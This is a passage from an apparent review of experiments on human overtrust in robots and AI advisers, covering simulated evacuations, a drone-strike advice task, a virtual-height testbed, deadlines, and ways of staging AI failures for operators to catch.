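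In the second building, the robot makes two obvious navigation errors. Participants then hear gunshots and screams. They see someone shot dead, and a nearby window shatters. The robot asks them to follow it and repeatedly recommends hiding, although exits are close by. Finally, it tries to lead them to a distant exit near the attacker, away from the exits they have seen other people use to escape. The researchers count following these recommendations as overtrust.

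Some participants get advice from a robot that is either humanoid or more machine-like. For another group, the robot announces an emergency and switches itself off without giving advice. Hiding from an attacker is sensible, and many people would do it on their own, so the robot's influence is the difference between the groups.

Holbrook and colleagues report, without figures, that participants took the attack seriously and behaved much as people had in earlier physical experiments. UC Merced's *How I AI*, a profile of Holbrook's laboratory, mentions a study in which more than half of the participants delayed evacuation because a robot told them to stay. It also reports that people were significantly more likely to follow humanoid robots than mechanical-looking ones. These findings are consistent with the mock fire, but "more than half" means little without the share who delayed when no robot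 told them to stay.

Participants also knew more about what might happen than those in the mock fire. During the consent process, research assistants mentioned that the simulated events might include life-threatening emergencies. The five quiet minutes in the first building were meant to make participants feel safe again. Whether this worked matters because someone expecting a disaster watches a robot differently from someone on a campus tour.

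### Advice on whether to kill

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) gave participants a decision of their own and an AI adviser, whereas an evacuee decides only whether to follow the robot. The experiments used a picture task about drone strikes, with no three-dimensional world to walk through. The researchers introduced the task with images of civilians, including children, and of the damage done by a strike.

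On each of 12 trials, participants saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each. Every photograph had a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants said which symbol it had carried and how confident they were. A robot agreed or disagreed, and participants answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them that it could process such images but could make mistakes, and that the decisions were theirs. It could not actually process the images, and it disagreed on half of the trials regardless of who was right. Participants did not learn during the task whether any of their answers were correct.

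| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 students in a laboratory | 423 people online |
| First answers that were correct | 72% | 65% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Kept their answer when the robot agreed | 99% | 98% |
| Reversed the decision to fire or withdraw when the robot disagreed | 62% | 67% |
| Final answers that were correct when the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

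Participants took the stakes into account. They were less willing to change their answer from "civilians" to "enemies" than the reverse, which suggests that bad advice to kill may be somewhat less persuasive than bad advice to hold fire. Those who kept their answer in the first experiment had also been more confident in it, with an average rating of 66 out of 100, compared with 49 for those who changed it.

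Holbrook and colleagues call this a strong tendency to overtrust unreliable AI. By the definition used here they are right, since random advice deserves no reliance. Whether participants reasoned badly is a separate matter. Let p be the probability that the participant's first answer is right and q the probability that the robot's is, and suppose that their errors are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the probability that it is the robot is

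q(1 − p) / [q(1 − p) + p(1 − q)]

This is above one half whenever q is larger than p. With only two possible answers, a participant who thinks the robot is more accurate should switch every time they disagree. In the second experiment, participants rated the robot's ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9, so switching was reasonable given their false belief about the robot. But the true value of q was 0.5. For a participant who was right 72 per cent of the time, the formula gives 0.28, so switching usually replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

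The task gave them little chance to correct that belief. A person who is right 70 per cent of the time and an AI that is right 90 per cent of the time would disagree on about four trials in 12. The random robot disagreed on six. Nobody could reliably tell a good adviser from a useless one from so small a difference. The robot had also agreed with every participant on the practice trial. The results probably apply best to an operator's first day with an unfamiliar system whose mistakes come to light much later. An operator who has seen the outcomes of a thousand recommendations can judge the system better, but is also more likely to be complacent.

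These experiments also bear on the difference between the maze and mock fire results. In the first experiment, some participants worked with a life-sized physical robot and others with a projection of it, with no detectable difference in how often they gave way. In the second, people sat at their own computers, as they had in the mazes, and gave way in two thirds of disagreements. They gave way almost as often to a plain machine that displayed its verdict in a text box as to a talking humanoid (65 per cent against 68). The robot's physical presence alone therefore seems unlikely to explain why all the mock fire's participants followed it. The small effect of appearance is also slightly at odds with the laboratory's reports that people follow humanoid robots more, although looks may matter more when choosing whom to follow in an attack than when classifying photographs.

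Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task was not particularly stressful, and they recommend virtual reality and participants with relevant experience for future work. The photographs went by quickly, but people could take as long as they liked to answer. The study therefore tested authority without a deadline, the reverse of the mazes.

### When the participant is in charge

A few experiments have begun to combine the two. Hu, Ryu and colleagues (2023), in *Nudging or Waiting?*, gave 20 people three minutes to leave a virtual smoke-filled school, shown in first person on a desktop screen. Participants earned money for valuables they picked up on the way, but lost it all if they ran out of time. Each person tried two robots, in random order. One headed for the exit at once and came back only if it lost sight of the participant. The other stayed close until the participant pressed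 a button to start the evacuation.

On the first attempt, people evacuated more slowly and with more mental effort when using the robot that waited for them to press the button. By the second attempt, this disadvantage had disappeared. If the results of this small study generalize, controlling a machine is an extra task that people do badly under a deadline until they have practised. A test that gives each operator only one emergency may mostly measure how new the controls are to them.

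Other studies in virtual reality put people in charge of a mission. In *Red or blue door*, 75 participants searched a series of rooms with an autonomous drone and could follow or disregard its advice after it had failed. In *The impact of anthropomorphic cues and explanations on trust*, 54 people carried out two military house searches on a treadmill and reported how much they trusted their robot before it failed, after it failed and at the end. Kennesaw State University's *New research examines trust in AI as first responders train* describes a game set after a mass-casualty event, in which participants decide which patients to treat first while a robot teammate gives subtle hints. In all three, participants can reject the machine's advice without having to take control of the machine.

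The operator in Tempe had a harder task because her car kept driving unless she intervened. In Holbrook and colleagues' task, the robot could not fire a missile and the trial waited for the participant's answer, so participants could not ignore the robot and hesitating caused no deaths. In the robot evacuations, a person who did nothing stayed where they were. None of these experiments shows whether people notice in time that a machine is doing the wrong thing when no one asks them for a decision.

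Operators may behave differently from evacuees. Robinette and colleagues cite experiments by Desai and colleagues in which people who could interrupt an autonomous robot typically stopped using its autonomous mode when it performed poorly. That matches the results of the survival maze but contradicts those of the bonus maze and the mock fire. An operator can switch to manual control, while an evacuee who abandons a guide may have no better idea of the way out. But people controlling robots also usually get steady feedback on how well the machine is doing, which supervisors of AI often lack.

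Responsibility for other people is also missing. The evacuees risked only their own virtual lives, and the drone task put imaginary civilians at risk, but participants did not have to answer to anyone for the result.

Most of these experiments also cannot detect the opposite mistake, rejecting a machine that is right. Participants who always ignored Holbrook and colleagues' random robot would have lost nothing on average, and those who walked away from the robot in the mock fire would have left by the nearest door. The mazes can reveal this mistake because some participants could turn down a robot that worked well. In the bonus version, 5 of the 30 people the robot had guided efficiently declined its help in the second round, three of them because they wanted to try the maze themselves. An operator who takes over from a sound system for that reason can cause an accident. An experiment to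 measure how often this happens under time pressure would need some episodes in which the AI's action looks wrong but is correct, and stopping it does harm.

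## How danger and deadlines are created without real harm

Danger and time pressure tend to occur together in emergencies, and many simulations, including the stressful runs of Moussaïd and colleagues, also introduce them together. This is a serious problem for research on operators, because feeling at risk seems to make people check a machine's advice more, while being short of time tends to make them check it less. An experiment that adds both and finds no change may have missed two large effects that cancelled each other out.

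### Making mistakes matter

In most laboratory studies of automation, a mistake has no consequences for the participant, so someone who distrusts an aid may follow it anyway. The psychologists Hoesterey and Onnasch define risk as the probability of a bad event multiplied by its severity. A researcher can raise the risk by making an accident more likely or more severe.

The simplest way to create danger or a deadline without real harm is with a cover story. Perkins and colleagues had people plan routes with an automated aid and described driving hazards along the way. Participants relied on the aid less when the hazards were greater. Lyons and Stokes found a different pattern in a military navigation task, where a higher chance of attack led people to rely more on an automated tool than on a human adviser. But the adviser gave no reasons and always contradicted the record of earlier attacks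 when the risk was high, so participants had good grounds for ignoring that advice even if the story did not frighten them.

Threatening to waste participants' time gives them something real to lose. Sato and colleagues told participants that they would have to repeat the experiment if they performed badly. Participants felt more at risk, but the threat had no overall effect on their performance, attention or trust. Chancey and colleagues threatened a longer session without extra pay and found that trust helped to explain how far participants complied with an aid, but only when they faced this threat.

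Money is also a real stake, although participants in Robinette and colleagues' mazes behaved differently when the stake was a bonus than when it was a simulated death. McGuire and Bernkopf (2023), in *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation*, paid 80 people, nearly all on active military duty, 40 cents for each correct answer in a pattern-learning task with two AI advisers, but told only half of them about the payments. Those who knew judged the better adviser's reliability more accurately. The researchers offered gains because the threat of losing money might itself have caused stress, so their results show the effect of motivation but provide little evidence about danger.

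### A ramp 70 metres up

Hoesterey and Onnasch wanted a consequence that participants would feel as a physical threat. They built the Virtual Reality Testbed for Risk and Automation Studies (ViRTRAS), in which people wearing a headset walk along a ramp either 0.5 or 70 metres above the ground.

The participant plays an operator on another planet, where clouds of information travel through tall transparent masts and sometimes freeze. A capsule carries the participant to the frozen cloud. A panel in the capsule shows atmospheric electricity, temperature, cosmic radiation and pH. Abnormal readings indicate which of six harmful atmospheres surrounds the ramp the participant will walk out on. Each atmosphere requires a different protective alloy, which the participant mixes in the capsule. If all four readings are normal, the ramp needs no protection. The participant then extends the ramp, walks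 out and resets the cloud with a hand-held controller.

If the alloy is wrong, the ramp starts to crack. Participants who do not get back to the capsule in time fall for 1.5 seconds before the scene fades to white, so they never experience the landing. In *Manipulating situational risk in human-automation research*, which introduced the testbed in 2021, height had medium to large effects on perceived risk, in both participants' ratings and objective measures.

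In 2022 the researchers used ViRTRAS to test how danger affects people's use of an automated aid. For 34 of the 65 participants, the aid named the atmosphere and gave the recipe for the alloy. For the other 31, it only narrowed the six harmful atmospheres to three, so they had to look at the readings to finish the job. The researchers told all participants that the aid was very reliable but that they should always verify its diagnosis for their own safety. The aid was always right. Each person completed 32 trials in eight blocks that alternated between the two heights. Half started at the low height and half at the high one, which avoids the fixed order that weakened the crowd study.

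Participants rated the ramp as riskier at 70 metres than at 0.5. Those with the full diagnosis also checked more of the necessary readings at 70 metres, and their trials took about 43 seconds instead of 39. Slow, careful walking could explain the longer trials but not the extra checking, which took place inside the capsule. Participants with the partial diagnosis checked about as much at both heights. Trust ratings did not differ between heights in either group.

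People whose aid gave a full diagnosis checked less than people whose aid gave a partial one, but danger narrowed the gap, from 0.94 standard deviations at a height of 0.5 metres to 0.69 at 70 metres. Hoesterey and Onnasch infer that studies without risk may overestimate how much highly automated aids discourage checking in real work.

Their sample calls for some caution. Of the 82 people who came to the laboratory, the researchers excluded three because they never checked the aid. Excluding outliers is common, but these three were the most complacent people in the study, and a researcher interested in the Tempe crash would most want to understand them. The researchers also turned away one person with a severe fear of heights, and another left after first seeing the drop.

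The aid never failed, and participants had unlimited time to check it. The experiment therefore shows that danger makes people more willing to check a machine, but not whether it helps them notice an error in time. In *How Can I Trust You?*, 40 drivers completed a low-risk drive and a high-risk drive, then a third in which the automation failed either early or late. Because all the failures came in the third drive, the design does not compare the same failure at two levels of danger.

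### Presence and habituation

A virtual drop works only if participants feel that they are standing above it. Hoesterey and Onnasch cite earlier studies in which virtual heights provoked physical and psychological reactions similar to those at real heights. Many participants took Kinateder and Warren's virtual fire alarm for part of the experiment. A drop has an advantage over the alarm because many people feel uneasy on a virtual ledge even though they know the floor is solid.

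But a virtual drop threatens only the participant. It suits studies of pilots or tower technicians, whose own mistakes can injure them. To study operators whose mistakes endanger other people, as in Tempe, researchers would need to put virtual bystanders at risk, and they could not assume that participants would respond as they do to a threat to themselves.

Repetition also weakens the sense of danger. In the 2022 experiment, participants felt less at risk in the last block than in the first, especially at 70 metres, though the high ramp still felt riskier at the end. Participants who always chose the right alloy never fell, so they experienced nothing during the session that confirmed the threat.

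People with the full diagnosis checked less as the session went on, but mostly at 0.5 metres, so the difference in checking between the two heights grew while the difference in felt risk shrank. Perhaps participants stopped feeling afraid but still knew what a mistake would lead to. An experimenter who discarded the later trials because fear had worn off would lose the trials in which height affected behaviour most.

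Long sessions in a headset are tiring, so Hoesterey and Onnasch suggest studying habituation over several visits. This would also suit research on complacency.

### Setting a deadline

To set a deadline, a researcher needs to know how fast people work without one. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. In earlier studies without a time limit, people took five to six seconds on average. Two seconds is therefore tight for almost everyone, five would rush only slower participants, and ten puts little pressure on most people.

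To put similar pressure on everyone, an experimenter can time each person first. If participant i has a median untimed response of m_i, the limit is

L_i = c × m_i

where c is a fraction below 1. With c at 0.6, someone who normally needs 20 seconds gets 12, and someone who needs 10 gets 6.

Even without a deadline, ViRTRAS participants became much faster during the session, so a time limit based on their first few trials would soon have stopped rushing them. The untimed trials used to set the limit should therefore come after people have learned the task. The limit must also leave enough time to check the advice. If reading two gauges takes at least six seconds, a five-second limit forces people to accept the advice or guess, and researchers can learn little about overtrust from their choice.

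Researchers can use time limits calibrated to each participant to study how time pressure changes behaviour, but not to test whether a particular system leaves its operator enough time, because real deadlines don't adjust to the operator. On the road in Tempe, a quick driver would have had the same time limit as a slow one.

How participants learn about the deadline also matters. In *Transfer from Highly Automated to Manual Control*, Schwarz, Brown and colleagues describe a test-track study of drivers taking back control from an automated car. Drivers responded to an urgent alert in 2.3 seconds on average, or 2.1 seconds when there was also an external threat. When a staged alert came with a countdown, they took 17 seconds, probably because they treated the countdown as permission to wait. A visible clock can therefore slow people down, even though experimenters often add one to create urgency.

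Deadlines also tend to increase workload. Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, gave people managing uncrewed vehicles 12 or 25 seconds to accept or reject automated advice. With the shorter limit, they used the advice less accurately and felt a higher workload. Researchers can raise workload without a deadline, too. In ViRTRAS, participants had to listen for their own operator number while they diagnosed the fault. Overloaded operators may miss a failure that they would have noticed, but not had time to confirm, if they were only rushed.

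Stress can also be induced without a deadline. Before the pattern-learning task, McGuire and Bernkopf put half of their participants through the Trier Social Stress Test, a 15-minute procedure that makes people feel judged and not in control. It raised their anxiety and their levels of the stress hormone cortisol. The stressed group trusted both AI advisers more than the unstressed group did, but overall did not rely on them more. ViRTRAS found nearly the opposite, as danger changed behaviour but did not change trust ratings. One possible reason is that checking the aid protected ViRTRAS participants from a fall, whereas nothing McGuire and Bernkopf's participants did with the AI could undo the stress they had already experienced.

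In *Collaborative robots can augment human cognition in regret-sensitive tasks*, people in headsets collect treasure in a virtual city while adversaries chase them and three robots report where the adversaries might be. The researchers list time pressure, fear, stress and competing demands as separate influences on decisions, but combine them on purpose because real environments are complex. As a result, they cannot tell which influence changed how people used the robots.

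### How deadlines affect reliance

The best-known finding is that people depend more on automated aids under time pressure. Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) observed this in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, using a simulated drone task in which an aid helped people detect targets. The extra dependence improved performance when the aid was highly reliable and worsened it when the aid was not.

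A simple model shows why. Suppose a person follows the aid on a share r of trials and judges alone on the rest. If the aid is right with probability a and the person with probability h, their overall accuracy is

r × a + (1 − r) × h

Suppose a person working alone is right 75 per cent of the time (h = 0.75), and a deadline raises the share of decisions on which they follow the aid (r) from 0.5 to 0.8. With a 95 per cent reliable aid, their accuracy rises from 85 to 91 per cent. With a 60 per cent reliable aid, it falls from about 68 to 63 per cent. Deadlines usually lower h too, which makes following the aid more sensible than it would be without a deadline.

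*Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, a follow-up, describes a similar result from Rice and Keller. Operators with plenty of time often ignored a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure, they tended to comply with the aid and matched or beat its performance.

Rieger and Manzey found no such benefit when they gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-ray images of luggage. In the experiment where the aid's advice came first, the shorter limit hurt performance with or without the aid. In the experiment where people inspected the image first, it hurt only those who had no aid. In both experiments, people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid alone.

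The most detailed evidence on AI advice comes from *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023). Participants prescribed medicine to sick aliens using a set of logical rules. An AI recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, a workable but inferior one 20 per cent of the time and a wrong one the remaining 20 per cent. People under time pressure saw a 60-second timer for each alien. If they overran, the timer turned red and went into negative numbers. Overrunning had no other consequence, so the timer created urgency without enforcing a limit.

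In an experiment with 316 people, a timer cut the average response time from 76 to 41 seconds when the AI's advice came first. Overreliance, the share of bad recommendations that participants matched, rose from 41 to 59 per cent. Their overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 0.77 to 0.74, while the accuracy of people working without the AI fell from 0.66 to 0.51. Part of the rise in overreliance may not reflect trust in the AI. Someone in a hurry could find an inferior medicine unaided, see that it works and stop looking. The researchers would count this as overreliance if the AI had recommended the same medicine.

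Other studies measure reliance by asking people for an answer before and after they see an AI's advice. Hua and colleagues did this with a simulated face recognition system that was right 92.3 per cent of the time. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a test in computational pathology that measured how far 28 participants shifted from their own estimate towards the AI's.

| Experiment | Measure of reliance | Low or no time pressure | High time pressure |
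|---|---|---|---|
| Swaroop and colleagues, advice shown first | Matched the AI when its advice was wrong or inferior | 41% | 59% |
| Swaroop and colleagues, advice shown after an initial answer | Same | 36% | 44% |
| Hua and colleagues | Changed their answer after seeing the advice | 14.8% | 17.7% |
| *Stuck on Suggestions* | Average shift towards the AI's estimate | 0.48 | 0.54 |

All four differences are in the same direction, but most are modest, and the rise for advice shown after an initial answer was only marginal. In Hua and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the faces for only two seconds made more mistakes, so they disagreed with the accurate system more often and had more occasions to switch. The shorter viewing time did not significantly increase their acceptance of the system's errors, but the system made only two errors in each condition, so the experiment could easily have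 missed a real increase. An earlier version with an easier set of faces found no significant effects.

The effect of time pressure also depends on which part of the decision the experimenter times. Swaroop and colleagues cite a study by Cao and colleagues in which people answered a question, saw an AI's advice and could then revise their answer. Less time for the initial answer did not consistently raise reliance on the AI, and less time for the revision usually lowered it. A likely explanation is that people in a hurry accept whatever happens if they do nothing. Doing nothing in that task preserved the person's own answer, but in a self-driving car it leaves the machine in control, so the same time pressure could increase reliance there.

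This makes it risky to assume that people always rely more on AI under time pressure. *Offloading Score* (2026) uses that assumption to validate a new measure of reliance on AI. Participants built web applications with AI tools in either one hour or four, and the researchers reasoned that a valid measure should give the one-hour group higher scores on average. A sound measure would fail this test if the shorter limit did not make people rely more on the tools. People may also use a tool more without changing how they work. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues found that people planning missile strikes used automation more often under time pressure, but their problem-solving strategies did not change significantly.

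Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) had earlier observed reliance more directly in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*. They had people uncover X-ray images with a mouse and recorded how much of each image someone inspected before deciding. This method lets a researcher tell an operator who checks and agrees from one who never looks.

### When people choose speed

In simulators, some people react faster than the situation requires. *Participants' Speed-Accuracy Trade-Off Behavior in High-Stress Situations in Simulator Studies* (Usai, Schäfer and colleagues, 2024) describes 24 drivers who played Tetris until their automated car asked them to take over. In one scenario, a broken-down vehicle blocked the middle lane of a motorway and dense traffic filled the left lane. Eight of the drivers got a warning that showed a red wall on the left and a green arrow pointing to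 the empty right lane, but three of them steered left and crashed.

Two of these drivers changed lanes immediately, which Usai and colleagues interpret as trading accuracy for speed. They accept that drivers may also have missed or misunderstood the signals. Another possible explanation is that the wall and the arrow vanished as soon as a driver took over, so those who took over fastest had the least time to see them.

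In the same paper, eight people in headsets collected objects in a virtual warehouse while the researchers timed them. When participants left a marked path, the view pulsed red and an alarm beeped. These warnings did not significantly reduce the time they spent off the path. In interviews, one participant had understood the sound and ignored it to save time, while another knew that something was wrong but not what. Usai and colleagues describe their observations from both simulators as qualitative, and too few people took part to show how common such behaviour is.

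A driver can take over quickly but badly. Schwarz and colleagues review a simulator study in which drivers had five or seven seconds of warning before an obstacle. Drivers could take over within a couple of seconds in both conditions, but with five seconds they braked more and had less time to check their blind spots. In Schwarz and colleagues' own study of 20 drivers, driving took another 15 to 25 seconds to return to normal after the physical takeover. An experiment that measures only the time until someone touches the controls would miss most of these effects.

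The speed of the AI's advice may matter too. In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026) tested 17 people who wore headsets and watched dimly lit ground from a virtual drone. When an object came into view, a marker appeared around it, and participants had 2.5 seconds to say whether it was a target. In half of the blocks, the marker's colour showed the AI's verdict instantly, and the verdict was right 78 per cent of the time. In the other half, the verdict came roughly 0.9 to 1.6 seconds later and was right 90 per cent of the time. When the AI was wrong, participants were right 50.2 per cent of the time with instant advice and 61.1 per cent with delayed advice.

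When the AI was wrong, participants in Baker and colleagues' study still chose the correct one of two options about half the time. If they had followed the AI blindly, they would have been wrong every time, so this result doesn't support the paper's conclusion that fast advice causes "blind compliance".

The researchers also changed the speed and accuracy of the advice together, so either could explain the difference. The colour disappeared after two seconds, so a late verdict may have been visible for less than half a second, and some people may have answered before it appeared. At the programmed error rates, each participant received about 33 wrong verdicts in the fast condition and 15 in the slow one. Separating the two explanations would take four conditions, with fast and slow advice at each level of accuracy. Everyone also had the same deadline and was in no danger, so the study does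 not show the effect of either deadlines or danger.

### Crossing danger with a deadline

None of these experiments varies danger and time pressure separately, but ViRTRAS could with few changes. Every participant would cross the ramp at both heights, and half would have a calibrated time limit for checking the aid. The table shows the expected manipulation-check results for each of the four conditions if danger and the deadline work as intended.

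| | No deadline | Calibrated deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 metres | Low felt risk, little sense of hurry, normal speed | Felt risk still low, but faster responses and a stronger sense of hurry |
| 70 metres | Higher felt risk and bodily arousal, with no more sense of hurry | Felt risk as high as without the deadline, and hurry as strong as on the low ramp |

Suppose that participants check 60 per cent of the necessary readings on the low ramp without a deadline. Height alone raises this to 80 per cent, the deadline alone lowers it to 40, and the two together bring it back to 60. A researcher who compared only the calmest condition with the most stressful one would report no effect. With all four, the researcher can also calculate the interaction, which is the effect of height under the deadline minus its effect without one:

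I = (C_high,deadline − C_low,deadline) − (C_high,none − C_low,none)

C is the percentage of necessary readings that people check. In this example, I is (60 − 40) − (80 − 60), or zero, so danger has the same effect with and without a deadline. If people facing both danger and a deadline checked only 45 per cent, I would be −15, because danger would add 5 points under the deadline instead of 20. With equal groups, detecting such an interaction takes about four times as many participants as detecting an average effect of the same size.

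Height can vary within each person, as it did in 2022, but the deadline should vary between people. Swaroop and colleagues learned this from an experiment in which 159 participants alternated between timed and untimed blocks. After working under time pressure once, people kept up much the same pace without timers. *Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task* describes a way to measure this carry-over directly. Its 72 students each did two sessions with a 95 per cent reliable aid, and the study covered every possible order of timed and untimed sessions.

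A deadline can also increase risk, as Hoesterey and Onnasch define it, because rushed people make more mistakes and a mistake on the high ramp can lead to a fall. The experimenter can limit this by ensuring that running out of time does not itself cause a fall. For example, the capsule could apply whatever alloy the aid recommends when the limit expires. Inaction would then also leave the machine in control, as it did in Tempe.

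Participants can rate how much risk and hurry they feel without leaving the virtual environment, as they did for risk in ViRTRAS. But de-Juan-Ripoll, Soler-Domínguez and colleagues (2018) argue in *Virtual Reality as a New Approach for Risk Taking Assessment* that questionnaires call for reflection, whereas people in real danger often act on impulse. Researchers can record heart rate and skin conductance, which rises as people sweat, without interrupting participants.

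Neither heart rate nor skin conductance can identify danger by itself. Walking raises heart rate, so the walk on the high ramp should be compared with the same walk on the low one. Skin conductance rises with fear, but also with effort, surprise and excitement, all of which a deadline can cause. Skin conductance also lags a few seconds behind events, so if an operator has two seconds to respond, the recording cannot show whether fear came before or after the decision.

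McGuire and Bernkopf recorded heart-rate variability and skin conductance with a wristband, but based their manipulation check on cortisol and an anxiety questionnaire. To measure cortisol, they had to test people only in the afternoon, ask them not to eat, smoke or exercise for an hour beforehand, and collect several saliva samples from each. Cortisol also rises too slowly to show which of 32 ramp crossings frightened someone, so a ViRTRAS experiment would still need ratings from each condition.

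## How an AI failure is staged

The aid in ViRTRAS was always right, so its users never had a mistake to catch. To test whether operators catch mistakes, an experimenter has to decide what the AI will do wrong, how visible the error will be, and how long the AI will work correctly before it fails. Each of these choices affects how many people notice the error.

| Failure | Example in a virtual control room | What the operator should do |
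|---|---|---|
| Missed event | Pressure climbs and the AI raises no alarm | Notice the gauge unprompted |
| False alarm | The AI reports a leak that does not exist | Check, then carry on |
| Wrong advice | The AI recommends closing the wrong valve | Reject the advice and find the right valve |
| Wrong action | The AI closes the wrong valve itself | Stop it and reopen the valve |
| Silent decline | The AI's diagnoses become less reliable over several hours | Start checking more of them |

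Wrong advice is the easiest AI failure to stage and score, because the operator responds to a specific recommendation. But the recommendation also signals when to check the system, and there is no such cue when the system misses an event. The safety operator in the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe got no alert in time to act on it, so experiments that use only wrong advice reveal little about how people respond in that position.

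Researchers can script the failure or let a live AI model produce it. A live model makes authentic mistakes, but the experimenter cannot choose when they happen. If it errs on 2 per cent of tasks and each participant supervises 30 of them, about 55 per cent of participants will never see an error, and the rest will see different errors. A script gives everyone the same error at the same moment, but its realism depends on how well the researcher understands the system.

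### The first failure

People who have seen a system fail may watch it differently afterwards. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) measured this with engineering students who supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a fault occurred, an alarm came on and an automated aid named the cause. Students could check the diagnosis by clicking on tanks, flow meters and graphs, which each showed their readings for ten seconds. Most diagnoses took two to four readings to verify. The researchers told the students the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and warned them to check its diagnosis before ordering a repair.

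In the first experiment, 42 students had an aid and 14 worked without one. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly over about two hours and then got one wrong. Of the 42 students with the aid, 18 (43 per cent) followed the wrong diagnosis. Only one of the 14 students without an aid (7 per cent) misdiagnosed the same fault, so the fault itself was not too difficult.

Of the 18 students who missed the error, 11 had opened every reading they needed, which suggests that most had not stopped checking. Students who caught the error spent longer than usual on each reading, while those who missed it spent the same time as they had when the aid was right.

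In the second experiment, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as each student had responded to a wrong diagnosis and asked what the student had seen. Of the 11 who followed the aid, six had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had, so an experimenter who recorded only clicks would have classed them as careful, but four of them could not correctly recall what the readings showed. Three remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which they would have seen if the aid had been right. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway.

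This experiment also varied when the failure came. All 88 students used an aid that carried out the repair once they agreed to its diagnosis. For half the students, the aid also made a mistake on the first fault. The table shows how many students followed the wrong diagnosis at the end.

| Correct diagnoses just before the final error | No earlier error | One error at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
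| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Of all the students, 20 per cent followed the aid's first error, but only 5 per cent followed its second. The difference is based on 11 people and is almost exactly at the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.049 by Fisher's exact test, which suits such small numbers). In the groups that worked with the aid for two hours, students who had seen an early error also checked more of the necessary readings (97 per cent, compared with 92 per cent for the others). These students' trust ratings recovered slowly as the aid kept working, but they kept checking at the higher rate.

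A longer run of good performance did not produce more errors, which is somewhat reassuring for experimenters who cannot keep people in a laboratory for weeks. But both runs fitted into a single day, and Manzey and colleagues point out that such effects usually develop over months or years. The size of the first-failure effect also varies. In earlier experiments with nearly the same task, 21 to 75 per cent of participants followed a wrong diagnosis.

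Researchers who reuse their participants can therefore badly underestimate how often a first error gets through. Suppose that 20 per cent of people miss the first error and 5 per cent miss each later one. If everyone faces four errors, the average miss rate is

(20 + 5 + 5 + 5) / 4 = 8.75 per cent

which is less than half the rate for the first. The remedy is to analyse each person's first failure separately, which requires many more participants. It also helps to hide when the failure is due. Manzey and colleagues told everyone in the second experiment to expect five half-hour blocks, though the session actually ended after one or four.

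All this assumes that people find out about the first failure, as they could in the life-support simulation, where the warning light stayed red after a wrong repair. An operator who never learns of an error has no reason to become more careful, so a researcher could probably stage several silent errors in one session if nothing revealed them. The researcher would have to treat anyone who noticed one as having experienced a failure from that point on.

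At the end of the first experiment, the students lost the aid altogether, which tested whether they could still do the job by hand. The wrong diagnosis instead tested whether they noticed that they needed to take over. Without the aid, the students diagnosed faults about as accurately as before. But those whose aid had carried out the repairs had become slightly worse at keeping oxygen within its limits, while students with the simpler aids had improved.

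### Failures that people do not notice

An experimenter who has an hour with each participant wants a failure that people recognise quickly. Robinette and colleagues dropped four kinds of robot failure after their pilot tests: searching endlessly, colliding with a wall, circling a single obstacle, and circling a large part of the maze. Participants needed several laps of the single obstacle to realise that anything was wrong, and one lap of the larger circuit could take minutes.

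Dropping these failures made sense in a study of how people treat a robot they have seen fail, but it would remove some of the most informative cases from a study of operators. Supervisors need to notice when a machine looks busy but is making no progress. The same problem is now common with AI agents. In the Reddit posts that Mittal and colleagues analysed, the failure users complained about most often was agents that kept running without making progress.

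Excluding subtle failures after pilot tests can greatly inflate the measured detection rate. Suppose half of a system's failures are obvious and operators notice 90 per cent of them, while the other half are subtle and operators notice 20 per cent. Operators then notice 55 per cent of all failures, but an experimenter who has excluded the subtle ones will report 90 per cent.

In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed 326 people online videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic bottle in the bin. Before and after the first video, participants bet two dollars on either the robot's next attempt or a coin toss. The researchers combined each choice with the participant's confidence in it to give a score from −5 (very confident in the coin) to 5 (very confident in the robot).

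| What the robot did | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Failed to grip the bottle | −3.4 |
| Froze for 15 seconds | −2.5 |
| Put a marker pen in a mug | −1.7 |
| Put a stapler in the bin | −0.7 |
| Put a reusable thermos in the bin | +0.2 |

The researchers had planned to use only the thermos as a wrong choice of object, but 42 per cent of those who saw it thought the robot had succeeded, so they added the stapler and the marker as mistakes people would recognise. The overall difference between the five failures narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests, so their exact ordering is uncertain. Still, participants seem to have judged the robot largely by how smoothly it moved. This is worrying for AI agents, whose wrong answers often read as fluently as their right ones. However, watching a short video is much less demanding than supervising a system.

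Researchers can use a pilot test to keep subtle failures while excluding ones that are impossible to detect. They tell a separate group that the episode contains an error and ask them to find it. If most succeed, people who miss the error during ordinary supervision had enough information to catch it. The students who worked without an aid in Manzey and colleagues' study served much the same purpose.

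### Robot malfunctions in virtual reality

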